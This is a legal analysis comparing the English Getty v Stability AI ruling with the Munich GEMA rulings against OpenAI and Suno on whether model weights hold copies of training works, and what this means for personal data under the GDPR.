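Copyright judges have had to decide whether training material is still in a model's weights, and whether a model trained abroad brings that material into the country. Data protection authorities have mostly avoided both questions. In rulings one week apart in November 2025, an English judge found no photographs in an image model's weights, and a German court found the lyrics of nine songs in the weights of two language models.

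### Getty's claim about an imported model

Getty Images accused Stability AI of copying millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. English copyright law covers copying done in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to show that some of the training took place there. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty accepted it had no such evidence and therefore dropped its claims about training, along with a claim about the model's output images. A later ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), records that Getty had fought the training claim as far as closing submissions. The judge, Joanna Smith, wanted the court's order to mention this so that nobody could suggest she had decided whether the training was lawful.

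Getty kept a claim about importing. If a factory abroad presses pirate CDs, English law cannot reach the factory, but a disc counts as an infringing copy on arrival if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty wanted the court to treat the model like the disc. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, lists what it had to prove:

1. Stability had imported the model into the UK, or had possessed or dealt in it there.
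2. The model was an "article" and also an "infringing copy".
3. Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

Getty won most of these points. Smith held that an article can be intangible. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that she thought denying protection merely because a copy is stored in an intangible medium would be inconsistent with the rest of the statute. She treated offering the weights for download, and the resulting downloads, as importation. According to Paul Weiss, she would also have found that Stability had the necessary knowledge, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermarks appeared.

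The claim failed because the model was not an infringing copy. Smith rejected Getty's argument that it was enough for the copying of its photographs to coincide with the making of the model.

The judge in the Getty case accepted that exposure to Getty's works had altered the model's weights but found that the finished model stored none of those works (quoted in Sookman, 2025). On her reading, an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, even if only temporarily.

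### The evidence about the photographs

According to the expert evidence, LAION-5B, a dataset used in the training, takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion take up 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset covers nearly 6 billion images, so the weights amount to less than one byte per image, and even a thumbnail takes up thousands of bytes.

The comparison proves that the model cannot hold most of its training images, but it could still hold a few. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate 175 million pictures from the captions of images that appeared many times in the training data. They found about a hundred near-copies of training images.

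Smith did not have to decide whether any of Getty's photographs were among such exceptions. Wilkins reports that Getty had difficulty proving that the weights had ever stored its works, and the argument Getty kept did not require that proof. Smith's finding is therefore weak evidence about any model from which someone can produce a recognisable work.

### Getty's appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. The High Court ruling describes the meaning of "infringing copy" as a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025) in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in November 2026. No judgment appears to be public as of early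 December.

The best argument for Getty is that developers could otherwise evade UK copyright law by doing abroad what might be unlawful in Britain, then offering the result to British customers. The import rule exists to stop people from doing the same with pirate CDs. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the case that UK copyright law does not apply to AI companies that train abroad.

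The word "copy" is a problem for Getty's reading. If an engineer abroad learns from a pirated manual and then designs a pump, nobody would call the pump a copy of the manual, even though the copying helped to produce it. Getty would have to explain why a model is different. Smith's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "copy" better, although it leaves a gap for models trained abroad on infringing copies.

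If Getty wins, memorization will no longer matter to this kind of claim. A court would instead look at how the developer made the model, much as South Korea's privacy regulator did when it ordered Alipay to destroy its scoring model.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) issued its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, on 11 November 2025. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

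GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions in German about a song's lyrics, lyricist, chorus, and first and second verses. For GPT-4o, they used custom assistants with web search switched off, so the model could not have looked up the lyrics. The answers contained errors, but the court found the lyrics clearly recognisable in them.

OpenAI objected that the lawyers had tried their prompts several times and had told the custom assistants that they were experts who knew every lyric. It also called nearly all the answers hallucinations because they differed from the originals. To show that a user can steer a model into producing almost anything, it submitted a 13-part riddle whose answers, put together, formed lines from two of the songs. One part asked for 6 times 6, and another asked for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup.

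The riddle helped GEMA more than OpenAI. Its author had to build the lines into the questions piece by piece, whereas GEMA's lawyers supplied little more than a title. Telling an assistant that it is an expert doesn't give it the lyrics either. The court also ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. GEMA could have strengthened its case by running the same prompts on songs released after training, but a model is very unlikely to guess a whole verse from a title.

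OpenAI argued in its defence that nobody could identify a set of data in the model that embodied a lyric. It said the model's parameters reflected relationships between words across the whole training set, and that the probability of a particular sequence arose only when the model processed a prompt.

The court said the model contained the lyrics in reproducible form, so it did not matter whether one called this storing, copying or reflecting patterns. German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work through it, directly or with technical aids. An MP3 file is a reproduction of a song even though compression has discarded part of the sound. The court also compared the weights to a type of JPEG file that spreads a picture's information throughout the file.

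EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information such as patterns. The court accepted that this exception can cover assembling training data, but held that it did not cover the lyrics in the finished models, because those copies served no further analysis. The court added that the exception does not cover training on protected works at all if developers cannot prevent memorization.

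The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and its answers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI had argued that nobody can yet make a model unlearn a particular text, and that such an order might force it to close its German service. The case is now on appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) listed the appeal as pending on 19 August, and no decision appears to have followed.

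### Training in America, copies in Germany

OpenAI ran its models on servers in several European countries, including Germany, so GEMA did not have to prove an import. The same Munich chamber dealt more directly with training abroad on 31 July 2026. It ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company that had trained its music generator in the United States.

The court treated the training and the finished model as separate infringements. According to the law firm Bristows, the court found that versions of the model on German servers had memorized GEMA's works, because short, open-ended prompts produced substantial parts of them. PPC Land reports that the court applied American copyright law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defence. The court ordered Suno to stop copying six works for training in the United States, and to stop storing them in the model and offering that model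 in Germany.

Few other claimants could use the first part of this ruling. Bristows explains that the court based its power over the American training on a German statute for collecting societies, which does not help a publisher or record label that sues alone. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the ruling is not final.

The finding about copies in the model is more widely useful to copyright owners, but it depends on memorization and on the model being on servers in Germany. If Suno moved the model to Ohio and gave Germans only hosted access, it would be much harder to argue that the weights were a copy in Germany. Songs that the model reproduced for German users could still infringe copyright there. English law has a similar limit, since Smith's finding of importation concerned weights that people downloaded.

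The EU's Court of Justice may soon say more in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, he found that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they retrieve and reuse press articles in real time. A chatbot can do this even if its model has memorized nothing, so the finding does not help decide what weights contain. The Court has not yet ruled, and it need not follow the opinion.

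### Whether the two rulings conflict

The English and German results look contradictory, but the courts had different evidence and applied different definitions.

| | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An image generator | Two language models |
| Works | A large archive of photographs | Nine well-known song lyrics |
| Evidence of copies in the weights | Getty could not prove any | Recognisable lyrics in answer to simple prompts |
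| Legal question | Is the imported model an "infringing copy"? | Do the weights reproduce the lyrics "in any form"? |
| How the model reached the country | People downloaded the weights | OpenAI ran it on servers there |

Much of the difference between the two rulings is factual. If GEMA had been unable to get a single recognisable line out of GPT-4o, the Munich court would have had no basis for finding memorization. Smith would have found it much harder to conclude that the model stored none of Getty's photographs if Getty had used simple prompts to get near-perfect copies of them. Under her test, a model that contains a copy can be an infringing copy, and she had already decided that downloading the model was importation.

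The English and German courts may still disagree about the law. Smith described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. OpenAI described its models similarly, but the Munich court thought this made no difference once the models had output the lyrics. No English court has yet decided whether a work scattered across billions of parameters is "stored" there. The Munich court's answer is more convincing, because a definition of storage that excluded such a work would also be hard to apply to compressed files.

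### What carries over to personal data

A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* warns that the Getty ruling could conflict with the view that weights are personal data. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because a finding about Getty's photographs is not evidence about anyone's medical records. The comparison between the size of a model and the size of its training data also does not apply to the French hospital group, whose model could be larger than the letters it was trained on.

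The Munich court's method of proving memorization would work well here for long passages. If the hospital's model, without access to Mme Durand's file, reproduced a paragraph of her letter when someone entered her name, a regulator could rule out chance as the court did. A two-word diagnosis is too short to rule out chance this way, so the regulator would need a comparison like the one Ronaghi and colleagues made with patients their model had never seen.

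The court's reply to OpenAI also weakens Hamburg's argument that a name split into tokens is not stored anywhere in a model. OpenAI and Hamburg both assume that information is stored only if it sits in one identifiable place. A copyright judgment does not bind a data protection regulator, but the regulator could adopt the court's reasoning, since "any information" in the GDPR is at least as broad as a copy "in any form".

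German copyright law and the GDPR differ on how hard the information can be to extract. The Munich court said a copy exists even if perceiving it requires special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, though it acknowledged that some legal scholars disagree. The GDPR counts only means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Text that is very hard to extract from a model might therefore be a reproduction under German copyright law without being personal data under the GDPR.

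Copyright and data protection law also protect different things. Copyright covers the wording of a text, so a model can disclose Mme Durand's ectopic pregnancy in new words without copying anything from her doctor's letter. A model that recites a drug leaflet may infringe copyright without revealing anything about a patient.

Smith's ruling on importation has only limited value for data protection. It supports the view that a developer offering weights for download is responsible for their arrival in another country, the disputed point in case D. But she was interpreting a British statute on imported goods, and *Lindqvist* remains the leading EU judgment on whether publishing data online is a transfer.

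Offshore training leaves a gap in British copyright law that has no exact counterpart in the GDPR. The GDPR can apply to a developer that trains a model in California if it offers the resulting chatbot in France.
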